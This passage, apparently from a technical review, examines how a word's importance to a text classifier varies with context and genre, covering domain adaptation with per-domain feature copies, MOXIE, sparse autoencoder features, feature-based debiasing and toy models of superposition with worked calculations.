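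Some workers saw a chart of how many favourable and unfavourable reviews contained the word. They gave more correct answers than workers who saw no chart, but did not find the system significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Workers who saw the chart together with example reviews or typical phrases did best. People can therefore see an accurate number for a word and still not understand why the word matters.

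If the explanation of "fit" is right, the word's weight depends on what reviewers of a product take for granted. Clothes often don't fit, so their reviewers should mention a good fit more readily, which would make the word a better sign of praise. This prediction is untested, since none of the five categories was clothing.

### A separate copy of every word for each kind of text

If a word needs different weights in different kinds of text, one can simply give it several. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, a paper that first appeared in 2007, shows how to do this without changing the learning algorithm. Applied to film and car reviews, the procedure is:

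1. Write the features of a text, such as its word counts, as a list x.
2. Make room for three copies of the list: a shared copy, a film copy and a car copy.
3. For a film review, fill in the shared and film copies and put zeros in the car copy, which gives (x, x, 0). For a car review, use (x, 0, x).
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on these longer lists.

A word's total weight is its shared weight plus its film weight in a film review, or plus its car weight in a car review. If "unpredictable" is praise for films and criticism for cars, training can give it a shared weight of 0, a film weight of +1 and a car weight of −1. In Daumé's own example, from part-of-speech tagging, "monitor" is more likely to be a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware, while "the" is a determiner in both.

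Training algorithms commonly add a penalty for large weights, which settles how a word's weight divides among the copies. Let g be the shared weight, and let w_film and w_car be the word's total weights in the two kinds of text. The penalty for that word is then proportional to

g² + (w_film − g)² + (w_car − g)²

which is smallest when g = (w_film + w_car)/3. The following table applies this formula to three cases (the numbers are worked examples and not experimental results):

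| Word | Shared | Film | Car | Total in films | Total in cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unpredictable", if it is praise for films | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "unpredictable", if it is neutral for films | −1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| "excellent" | +2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1 | +1 |

In the second row, the word has no effect on film reviews, yet its film weight is +1/3 because that weight cancels the shared one. Anyone who read only the film weight would think the word was praise for films. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) uses the same sums for the total weights but counts the penalty on the shared weight once for each domain. This changes the divisor from 3 to 4 but does not change the first row.

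Daumé inspected the weights a classifier learned for finding names in six kinds of text. By default, the lower-case word "bush" indicated a person, because writers seldom mention the plant. It was an especially strong sign of a person in Usenet posts, where people often wrote about the president without capitalising his name. In conversations, people talked about bushes as plants, and the weights changed accordingly. An initial capital generally suggested a name, but the classifier learned no extra weight for it in broadcast news transcripts, which have no capitals. In Usenet posts the extra weights were negative, because many email and web addresses match the same pattern.

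The clearest evidence that shared features need different weights comes from his experiment on tagging biomedical abstracts. A tagger trained only on a small biomedical sample mislabeled 4.15% of words. Adding about 84 times as much text from the *Wall Street Journal*, with one set of weights for both, raised the error rate to 5.43%. Giving the newspaper text less influence brought the rate back to 4.15%, no better than leaving that text out. Adding separate copies of each feature for the two kinds of text lowered it to 3.61%. The newspaper text helped once the tagger could weight the same feature differently in each kind of text.

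On eight sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, using separate copies of features led to more errors than pooling all the data. Daumé suspected that these sections were too similar to the other texts for the extra weights to be worth learning.

His experiments were all on tagging and similar tasks, not sentiment. The method also needs labelled examples from every kind of text, and someone has to specify which kind each text is. It shows how a model can use the context once it is known, but not how to infer that context from the words.

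### How many words change sides

Mansour and colleagues argue that few words behave like "unpredictable", which would make it a poor guide to words in general. Their 27 domains were reviews of 25 types of Amazon product, hotel reviews and tweets. For each domain they listed the 1,000 single words or two-word phrases most strongly associated with a positive or negative label. Most of those that appeared on several lists had the same polarity on all of them. "Waste" was on 20 lists and always negative. "Highly" was on 23 and positive on all but the list for tools and hardware. "Refund" was on 20 and negative on all but the list for gourmet food. These exceptions are doubtful, since there were only 28 labelled reviews of tools and hardware and 416 of gourmet food.

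They also trained a classifier with one weight per feature on 26 product domains and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each domain. The average accuracy, calculated from their results, was 92.0%, compared with 92.3% for classifiers trained on the domain they were tested on. The difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that outright reversals are rare in product reviews. It is weaker evidence about words that matter for one product and are neutral for another, because such a word drops off the second product's list and never counts as a reversal. Only 13 features were common to 20 lists, and none was on all 27. Some of the missing words were probably rare in the other domains, in which case a single weight for each would still work. The counts don't distinguish those words from the ones that lost their importance.

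The pooled classifier also trained on at least 35,000 labelled reviews, while each specialist had at most 2,000. The extra data made its weights more reliable, so it could do well even if they were slightly wrong for every product. A fairer test would train on the same pooled data with and without separate copies of the features for each product. Mansour and colleagues tried Daumé's method, which adds such copies, and found it less accurate than pooling in nearly every domain. But they treated the 26 other domains as one to limit the number of features, and acknowledged that this probably weakened the method.

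Their results are also mostly about topic. Twenty-six of the domains consist of reviews, so the product varies while the genre stays the same. The exception is tweets, where the pooled classifier scored 68.5% and the specialist scored 72.8%. That gap may not be due to genre, because the tweet labels came from moods such as joviality and hostility, while the review labels came from star ratings.

### One word in many sentences

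A word's importance also varies between sentences of the same kind. Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, measured this variation with two models. The inference model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the paraphrase model predicts whether two sentences have the same meaning. For each model, they trained a second network to mask as many words as possible without changing the model's prediction. A word's importance score reflects how strongly the second network tends to keep it.

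For each word that occurred often enough, Javorský and colleagues took the difference between its highest and lowest importance scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, they report differences of up to about 0.5 for the paraphrase model and closer to 1 for the inference model. They attribute the inference model's wider range to its data. A decision about inference, especially about a contradiction, is likely to depend on one word or a few words, and the same word will be decisive in one sentence and irrelevant in another.

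The scores reflect something about meaning. Removing the 30% of words that the inference model's scores ranked lowest reduced the paraphrase model's accuracy by only 2.5 points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 15.1 points. However, the ranges probably exaggerate how much a word's importance varies. Javorský and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest in every sentence was 0 and the highest was 1. A word whose importance never changed could therefore score 1 among less important words and 0 among more important ones. The gap between a word's highest and lowest scores also tends to grow with the number of times it occurs, even if the variation is only noise. The scores did not depend on context alone, since nouns, verbs and adjectives scored higher on average than determiners and conjunctions.

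Kumar, Dixit and Shah (2021), in *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words*, went further and trained a model to predict a word's influence from the word and its context. Their system, MOXIE, examines an existing sentiment classifier, called the teacher:

1. Run the teacher on a sentence such as "very, very slow" and record z, the vector from which it computes its verdict.
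2. Replace one word, here "slow", with a mask and record the new vector z′. The difference z − z′ represents the influence of "slow" in this sentence.
3. Train a second model, the student, to predict that difference. It processes the masked sentence and the missing word separately and combines them only at the end.
4. Add the predicted difference to z′, and let the teacher's last layer turn the result into a verdict.

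The student's predictions can be checked against the teacher's, which is an advantage over an ordinary word score. Kumar and colleagues counted a sentence as correct only if the student matched the teacher's prediction whichever word was masked. The student did so for 87% to 90% of test sentences, depending on the teacher, compared with 73% to 82% for a baseline that used only the masked sentence. The improvement shows that the student makes good use of the missing word. But Kumar and colleagues did not test a student that adds the same vector for "slow" in every sentence, which might also have beaten the baseline, so the improvement doesn't show that the word's influence varies with context.

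Kumar and colleagues' other tests depend more directly on context. They used the student model to look for single-word replacements that should reverse the teacher model's classification, and found some in 580 of 872 sentences. They then ran the student's ten best replacements for each position through the teacher. For the median position, 90% of them reversed the classification.

MOXIE also calculates what share of the vocabulary would reverse the prediction if substituted for a given word, counting only words of the same part of speech. If the share is zero, the rest of the sentence determines the prediction, however emotive the word is. When used to choose which words to mask in 49 sentences that the teacher had misclassified, this measure was about as good as LIME at correcting the prediction, even though MOXIE, unlike LIME, doesn't learn from variants of each test sentence. MOXIE's direct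 influence scores did worse than LIME.

All the sentences came from film reviews, so these results don't involve a change of genre, but they do show how a word's effect can vary with context. Kumar and colleagues searched for places where the teacher would give a favourable verdict with the word "straight" and an unfavourable one with "lesbian". The student predicted 709 such places, and 18 where the reverse was true. The teacher's actual verdicts matched 65% of the favourable predictions and 76% of the unfavourable ones, so between 41% and 65% of the 709 cases must be genuine. A single score for "lesbian" would have averaged those sentences with others in which the choice of word didn't change the verdict.

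## The case for looking at internal features instead of words

After "The girls that the teacher sees", a language model should predict "have" and not "has", although the nearest noun, "teacher", is singular. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) traced how two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, make this choice. Some internal features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect where the clause "that the teacher sees" ends and help carry the subject's number to that point, where further features make the matching verb form more likely. "Girls" matters here because it activates features for a plural subject, as "boys" or "managers" would. On this view, a prediction depends on features that the model computes from the words.

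If that is right, each internal feature should have a steady effect even where a word's importance changes. To check this, researchers must first find the features. Most neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's activations, have no single meaning, so researchers can't simply treat each neuron as a feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such mixtures, because each feature would then be spread over many neurons.

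### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Bricken and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, applied one to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. For each token, the autoencoder takes the vector x of 512 activations and does two things:

1. The encoder calculates how active each feature is: fᵢ = max(0, (Wₑ(x − b) + c)ᵢ). The matrix Wₑ and the vectors b and c are learned, and no fᵢ can be negative.
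2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a learned vector of length 1.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases with every unit of activity, so for any one token nearly all the fᵢ end up at zero. Without the penalty, there would be infinitely many ways to write x as a sum of directions, because the list is usually longer than the vector. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes enforcing sparsity instead by keeping the k largest feature values and setting the others to zero.

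The autoencoder learns features without being told which ones to look for. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with lists of between 512 and 131,072 features. To measure how much a list captures, they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's improvement to prediction with 4,096 features, and 94.5% with the longest list. They warn against reading too much into these percentages because they expect each further gain to require increasingly more features.

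### Removing and amplifying a feature

One of the features that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. These figures show when the feature is active, but not whether the model uses it.

They therefore subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations throughout a passage and let the model continue from there, which made its predictions of Arabic characters worse. They also fixed features at a high value while the model wrote, and the resulting text matched their interpretation of each feature. These tests are informative because the autoencoder learns only from activations, not from the model's output, so its training can't by itself explain why removing a feature changes the output in the expected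 way.

The case studies used easy features, chosen because a program can recognise Arabic script or a DNA sequence. For a broader sample, one researcher rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using passages from the whole range of their activity. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

### "The" in mathematical prose

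Many of the features respond to a common word in only one kind of text. The shortest list, with 512 features, includes one that is most active on "the" in mathematical prose. It makes words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. It is also active on "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows, so it seems to predict mathematical noun phrases more than detect "the".

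Longer lists of features contain narrower versions of this one. A list of 16,384 features includes one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Another, for "the" in abstract algebra and topology, promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". An even longer list has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. These contexts differ in topic at least as much as in genre.

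Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. It also occurs with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The list of 512 had one feature for base64, and the list of 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. This division reflects the model's vocabulary, in which two neighbouring digits would form a single token, so a token with one digit is never followed by another digit. The third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for.

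The number of features an autoencoder finds for "the" depends on the length of its list, so it can't determine how many roles the word has in the model. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has an ideal set of features, which short lists summarise. Alternatively, the sparsity penalty may create some of the features that combine a word with its context. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the paper, that a model stores "the" and "mathematical prose" as two directions at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate features would have a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them would reconstruct the same vector with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with a long enough list could therefore learn a combined feature even if the model kept the word and the context separate. Bricken and colleagues also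 mention that two coordinates, a token and a context, might describe all such features.

A control experiment rules out the simpler explanation that the features merely reflect patterns in the training text. The team shuffled the entries in each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of the autoencoder's features were for single words, but the team could make little sense of the rest. Features for words in context therefore reflect something the model has learned. If a word matters in only some texts, one might expect the model to store these as intersection features. That question is easier to settle in small artificial networks whose true features are known.

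### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues used internal features to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong distinction. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these data, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either one. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier based on Gemma-2-2B matched the person's gender 81.9% of the time and the profession only 67.7%.

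The repair had four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy. The effect of a feature a on a quantity m is m(x with a set to 0) − m(x), where m is −log of the probability given to the correct label. Running the model once per feature would take too long, so they approximated the effects with integrated gradients, applied to features instead of words.
2. Have a person inspect the features with the largest effects, looking at passages that activate each one and at the words it promotes.
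3. Set every feature that the person judges irrelevant to profession to zero.
4. Retrain the linear classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

The person judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma. One of the features judged irrelevant promoted language associated with women in biographies of women. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test. The ideal accuracy for gender is 50%, and "worst group" is the accuracy on the one of the four groups that the classifier handled worst.

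| Model | Stage | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia-70M | Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-70M | Removed and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Features removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Removed and retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

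Classifiers trained on balanced data reached 93.0% and 95.0% accuracy for profession, so the repair recovered nearly all of that accuracy without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining on the original data did not bring the bias back, presumably because the activations now carried little information about gender.

Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. Removing neurons instead of features did not work either, even when the researchers used the balanced labels to pick the neurons most responsible for the bias. Accuracy for the worst group rose only to 41.5% in Pythia and fell to 5.6% in Gemma, because the neurons that helped identify gender also helped identify profession. A rival method that classifies biographies by their similarity to a set of concepts did better, at 67.7% in Pythia and 86.7%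 in Gemma, but still worse than the retrained classifiers.

None of these comparisons involved deleting words. One could mask "she", "her" and first names in the biographies and retrain, much as Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers improved a newsgroup classifier by deleting header words. The experiment is strong evidence that features are better units than neurons for this kind of repair, but it doesn't show whether they are better than words. One likely advantage of features is that a single feature can cover many words, including some that nobody would think to list.

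### Labels that hide a feature's dependence on context

The person in that experiment inspected fewer than 70 features per model. When each layer has tens of thousands of features, researchers usually use another language model to write a short label for each feature, based on passages that activate it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested whether these labels are reliable. The study used Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, and the Llama Scope autoencoders, which have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

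They first reproduced the kind of result Anthropic reported. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

Other features did not fit their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". With this feature suppressed, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", responded just as strongly to exposure in photography, so it does not require the context its label describes.

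Labels can also omit a context that a feature requires. The labels of three coffee features did not show how the features differed in this respect. The feature for mentions of coffee did not depend on the surrounding words. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on "coffee" by itself, but it was active on words after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison" and "drank poison". The third feature was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".

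The labels also did not distinguish similar features from one another. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". By their figures, only two of the five sets of terms activated the matching feature more than the other four.

Ronge and colleagues used selected examples and say they lacked the resources to be representative, so the study shows that bad labels are easy to find but not how common they are. Some of the examples are also stronger evidence against the labels than against the features. Poison in a cup is something to drink, so "what someone is drinking" would describe the second feature fairly well. It would then be a word-in-context feature of the kind the internal view predicts, with a label that named what usually fills the role instead of the role itself.

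One response is to stop inferring labels from example passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model can explain features it has not seen before, and reversing a direction shifts the meaning of the explanation accordingly. Ronge and colleagues prefer to judge features by how manipulating them changes the output, but their own attempts gave erratic results. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting produced tennis.

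Some of this may be due to the choice of autoencoders. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features that respond to a single word and checked how far the word dropped in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. With Llama Scope, the word stayed within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, which suggests that other features carried the same information. Features from two other families of autoencoders were harder to replace, so the coffee tests would be worth repeating with another family.

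### Features that respond to a few telltale words

If a feature is only a detector for a word, it adds nothing to an explanation that names the word. Few features are so simple. Cho and colleagues applied a strict test for features dominated by one word and its variants, and found 364 in the model GPT-2 Small, 91% of them in its first layer. That is about 0.1% of the model's 294,912 features. (They report 1.48%, because they divide by the number of features in a single layer.)

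A feature that appears to represent something abstract can still depend on a handful of cues. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. For the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they inserted a few of the feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting even small increases.

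Ma and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining features. It wrote texts that activated each feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased passages of reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". None met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. That definition is strict, since a few counterexamples can disqualify a feature that tracks reasoning most of the time. The researchers also point out that a model could represent reasoning across many features.

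Their explanation for the result is again the sparsity penalty. Suppose that passages of reasoning share one cue, such as the word "wait", and otherwise vary in many ways. Write the activations as h = av + bg, where v is the direction of the cue and g is random variation, with an average squared length of 1, spread over n other directions. In their simplified model, the penalty reduces every coordinate by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is a single large coordinate and survives. The variation consists of many small ones, and the fraction of its squared length that survives is on average at most

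√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

For λ = b, this limit is 48% with 4 directions and 5% with 16 (calculated here from their formula). So an autoencoder can lose most of a varied property but keep the cue that accompanies it.

Genre features are open to the same doubt. A feature that activates on legal rulings but not on film reviews might only detect the word "plaintiff". The doubt is less damaging for genre than for reasoning, because Kessler and colleagues' definition requires a genre to have formal cues. A genre feature should respond to many such cues and still activate when any one of them is removed.

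### Interference weights

Even a correctly labelled feature may have effects that an analyst would miss by studying a single text. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, explain why. They return to Elhage and colleagues' small network, which rebuilds a compressed list of features x:

x′ = max(0, Ux + c), with U = WᵀW

Here W is the matrix that compresses the features, and Uᵢⱼ is the effective weight from feature j to the rebuilt feature i. Ideally each feature would affect only itself, but because the feature directions overlap, many weights between different features are not zero. These interference weights are a real part of the network, but they are essentially noise, and they either raise the loss or fail to lower it.

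A small calculation, which is not in the note, illustrates the consequences. Suppose five features lie in two dimensions, with directions 72° apart. The weight between neighbours is cos 72° = 0.31, the weight between features two steps apart is cos 144° = −0.81, and c is −0.31 for every feature. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the network rebuilds it at 0.69 and correctly sets the other four to 0. If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, each suppresses the other to 0, while feature 2 receives 0.31 from both and ends up at 0.31. The output then contains only feature 2, which is not present in the input, and omits the two features that are. An example in which only feature 1 is active is not enough to predict this error.

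An explanation of one text can leave out most of the weights, because it only has to cover the features active in that text. A general account of what a feature does has to deal with all the weights. Olah and colleagues say that Anthropic turned to tracing single examples largely to avoid interference weights, and that these weights may be the main obstacle to general accounts.

Real language models also show signs of interference. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their model from different random starting points, and both developed a feature for "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. The two features were active on almost exactly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.98, but their weights on next tokens were negatively correlated. The only next token that both strongly promoted was the full stop that follows "pone" in a citation, and the remaining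 weights looked like noise.

Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem because, for base64, real and interference weights overlap in size. A more principled test is to delete a weight and see whether the loss rises, but 10 million features have 100 trillion weights between them, too many to test one by one. In their toy networks, Olah and colleagues had some success with measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary and place low confidence in them.

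Olah and colleagues trained a toy network on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. Features that belong to different genres would also rarely occur together. If real models behave the same way, analyzing ordinary film reviews would not show how their features affect those for legal rulings. The effects would appear only in a text that mixed the two.

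### Scoring features instead of words

After splitting a model's activations into features, an analyst still has to decide how much each feature contributed. The available tools are mostly the ones used for words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested three of them on sentences from film reviews. They trained simple sentiment classifiers on the features of one layer of GPT-2 Small and scored each feature with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they amplified the features one at a time and measured how the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

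For a classifier with one hidden layer, the three methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods predicted the direction of the effects. Part of this gap may come from the design, because the scores explain the added classifier while the interventions change the language model's own output.

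With a purely linear classifier, the best predictor of the direction of a feature's effect was the classifier's weight for that feature, which had a correlation of 0.41 with the measured effects. Each weight is the same for every sentence, so this result gives modest support to the idea that internal features have a steady effect, although all the sentences came from one genre. SHAP scores averaged over many sentences did not predict direction at all. For a linear model, these scores measure departures from the average, so they tend to cancel out when averaged.

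Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, a feature whose activity had changed scored higher than one whose activity had not about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, close to chance. The scores were therefore useful for identifying features that had become active, but not those that had become inactive.

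Word scores are still useful alongside feature scores, since a reader will often want to know which words activated an important feature. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) first scores the features, then passes those scores back through the autoencoder's encoder to the input tokens. Each word's score then represents its contribution to the features that mattered, and any error in the feature scores carries over to the word scores.

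## Does importance that varies with context change what a small model stores?

Language models have features for "the" in mathematical prose, possibly because the word matters there in a way it doesn't elsewhere. Experimenters can test this idea in small artificial networks, because they decide when each feature matters and can read from the weights which features the network kept. The result depends on whether the network has any information about the context. If it has none, importance that varies with context has exactly the same effect as a fixed importance equal to its average.

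### A network that has to compress its features

The networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers and rebuild it as x′:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the matrix W and the constants b (the biases) to minimise the importance-weighted squared error. In the data, each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

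Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the second is interference from the other features. If ‖Wᵢ‖² is close to 1, the network has stored the feature, and if it is close to 0, the network has dropped it. The diagonal of WᵀW therefore shows how many features are stored, and the off-diagonal entries show which features interfere.

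The model had five dimensions in which to store 20 features of decreasing importance. Without a ReLU, it kept only the five most important features. With a ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. When features were active less often, it stored more than five by letting some overlap, starting with the less important ones.

The overlapping features often formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as in Shi and colleagues' two-feature example. When only one feature in a pair is active, the other's readout is negative and the ReLU sets it to 0, so errors arise only when both are active. Elhage and colleagues studied two features that share a single number, and compared this arrangement, W = [1, −1], with storing only one feature, W = [1, 0] or [0, 1]. They varied how rare the features were and made the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first.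 The best arrangement switched abruptly as these settings changed. A feature's importance therefore affects what the network stores, at least when that importance is the same for every input.

### Features that occur together and features that don't

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together but kept each feature's importance fixed. In a correlated set, a single random draw decided whether all the features were zero. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

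Training tended to place correlated features at right angles to keep them from interfering. When there was too little room for that, it placed them close together, so that each reinforced the other's readout. When there was even less room, it merged two features a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and discarded their difference. In one experiment with three correlated pairs, very rare features formed a hexagon with the two features of each pair side by side, and the pairs gradually merged as the features became more common. Training tended to let anti-correlated features interfere, preferably by pointing them in opposite directions.

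A larger network with two sets of correlated features combined these tendencies. The network as a whole was in superposition, but features within each set were nearly at right angles to one another. If real models behave the same way, and each genre has its own set of features, most interference would be between genres rather than within them. Elhage and colleagues say only that this would be useful if it held in real networks.

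### Comedies and tragedies

A feature can matter more in one genre than in another even if it is equally common in both. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a study james__p posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, gives the example of a model that reads comedies and tragedies. Repetition may be crucial for recognising a comic device, while exclamation marks may matter more in a tragedy, even though each occurs equally often in both genres. One might expect a network to save space by storing two such features in the same place, since the two never matter at the same time.

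To test this, james__p trained networks of Elhage and colleagues' design, each with ten dimensions, on 20 independent features. Each example was randomly labelled "comedy" or "tragedy". Only errors on the first ten features counted towards the loss for comedies, and only errors on the last ten for tragedies. The network received the features but not the label. For comparison, james__p also trained networks for which errors on all 20 features always counted, and one for which the label determined which ten features were set to zero.

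| What the label does | Features stored | Interference within each group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Decides which ten features count | about 16 to 18 | yes |
| Nothing (all 20 always count) | about 16 to 18 | yes |
| Decides which ten features can occur | 20 | none |

In the first two conditions, the networks tended to drop the less important features, and features interfered as readily within a group as between groups. Only the third condition, which made the two groups anti-correlated, let the network store all the features.

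The result surprised james__p, who had expected the label to encourage sharing. The post explains it by supposing that repetition and exclamation marks share one direction. The network would then reconstruct their sum for each of them. In a comedy, only repetition matters, but any exclamation marks would still add to the readout for repetition, because they are in the input even when they don't matter.

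The experiment is weak evidence by itself, because it compares three runs in each of the first two conditions and the counts come from looking at plots. But the conclusion follows from a short calculation, so it doesn't depend on the runs.

### Why the label makes no difference

Let C be the context and Iᵢ(C) the importance of feature i in that context. The network's output x′ depends only on x. If C is independent of x, it is also independent of the error, so for any weights and biases the expected loss is

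E[Σᵢ Iᵢ(C)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²] = Σᵢ E[Iᵢ(C)] × E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²]

The right-hand side is the loss of a network whose features have the fixed importances E[Iᵢ(C)], the averages over contexts. The two losses are equal for every setting of the weights, so the same settings minimize both.

When comedies and tragedies are equally likely, each feature's average importance is half its importance in the genre where it counts. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying every importance by the same number leaves the best solution unchanged, so the labelled and unlabelled tasks have the same solutions, and the random labels only add noise to training. A commenter on the post reached the same conclusion informally, reasoning that ignoring a random half of the answers amounts to giving each group the fixed importances 0.7, 0.49 and so on.

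The proof uses neither the ReLU nor the number of layers, so it also applies to a much larger network, as long as the network sees only x and the label is independent of x.

Two features that share a single number show what each arrangement costs. Suppose that each is active with probability p, that active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there is no bias. The first feature counts in comedies and the second in tragedies, with equal odds. (This worked example, like the other costs below, does not come from the papers.)

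| Arrangement | Label decides which counts | Both always count | Label decides, features never occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, W = [1, 1] | p/3 | 2p/3 | p/3 |
| Only one stored, W = [1, 0] | p/6 | p/3 | p/6 |
| Opposite directions, W = [1, −1] | p²/6 | p²/3 | 0 |

In the first row, the error on each feature is the value of the other one. An active value has a mean square of 1/3, so the average squared error is p/3 whichever feature counts. In the second row, the stored feature has no error, and the missing one has an average squared error of p/3 in the half of cases where it counts. In the third row, errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². The network then outputs the larger feature minus the smaller one, and rebuilds the smaller one as 0. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose mean square is 1/6.

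Removing the label doubles every loss but doesn't change the ranking. If p = 0.1, the losses with the label are 0.033, 0.017 and 0.0017. Preventing the features from occurring together, as in the last column, removes the only errors that opposite directions produce.

These figures are for the case where every stored direction has length 1. If training can shorten the shared direction, its best length is 1/√2, which lowers its loss to p/6 − p²/8, slightly below the loss from storing one feature. At p = 0.1, this is still about nine times the loss from using opposite directions.

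How common each genre is matters more than the genre label. Suppose tragedies make up a share s of all texts, with s below one half. Storing only the comedy feature now gives a loss of sp/3, while storing both features in opposite directions still gives p²/6. Of these two arrangements, the one that stores the tragedy feature is better only if p is less than 2s. If 5% of texts are tragedies, a tragedy feature that is active in more than 10% of all texts isn't worth storing, however much it matters in a tragedy. A network that can't identify the genre treats a feature that is vital in a few texts the same as one that is slightly important in all of them.

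### Writing the genre into the features

The third condition of the experiment suggests how varying importance could affect storage after all. james__p rewrites the 20 features as a list of 40 entries. In a comedy, the first 20 entries hold x and the last 20 are zero; in a tragedy, the halves are swapped. Each entry can then have a fixed importance. The middle 20 entries hold tragedy features in comedies and comedy features in tragedies, so their importance is always zero and one can drop them.

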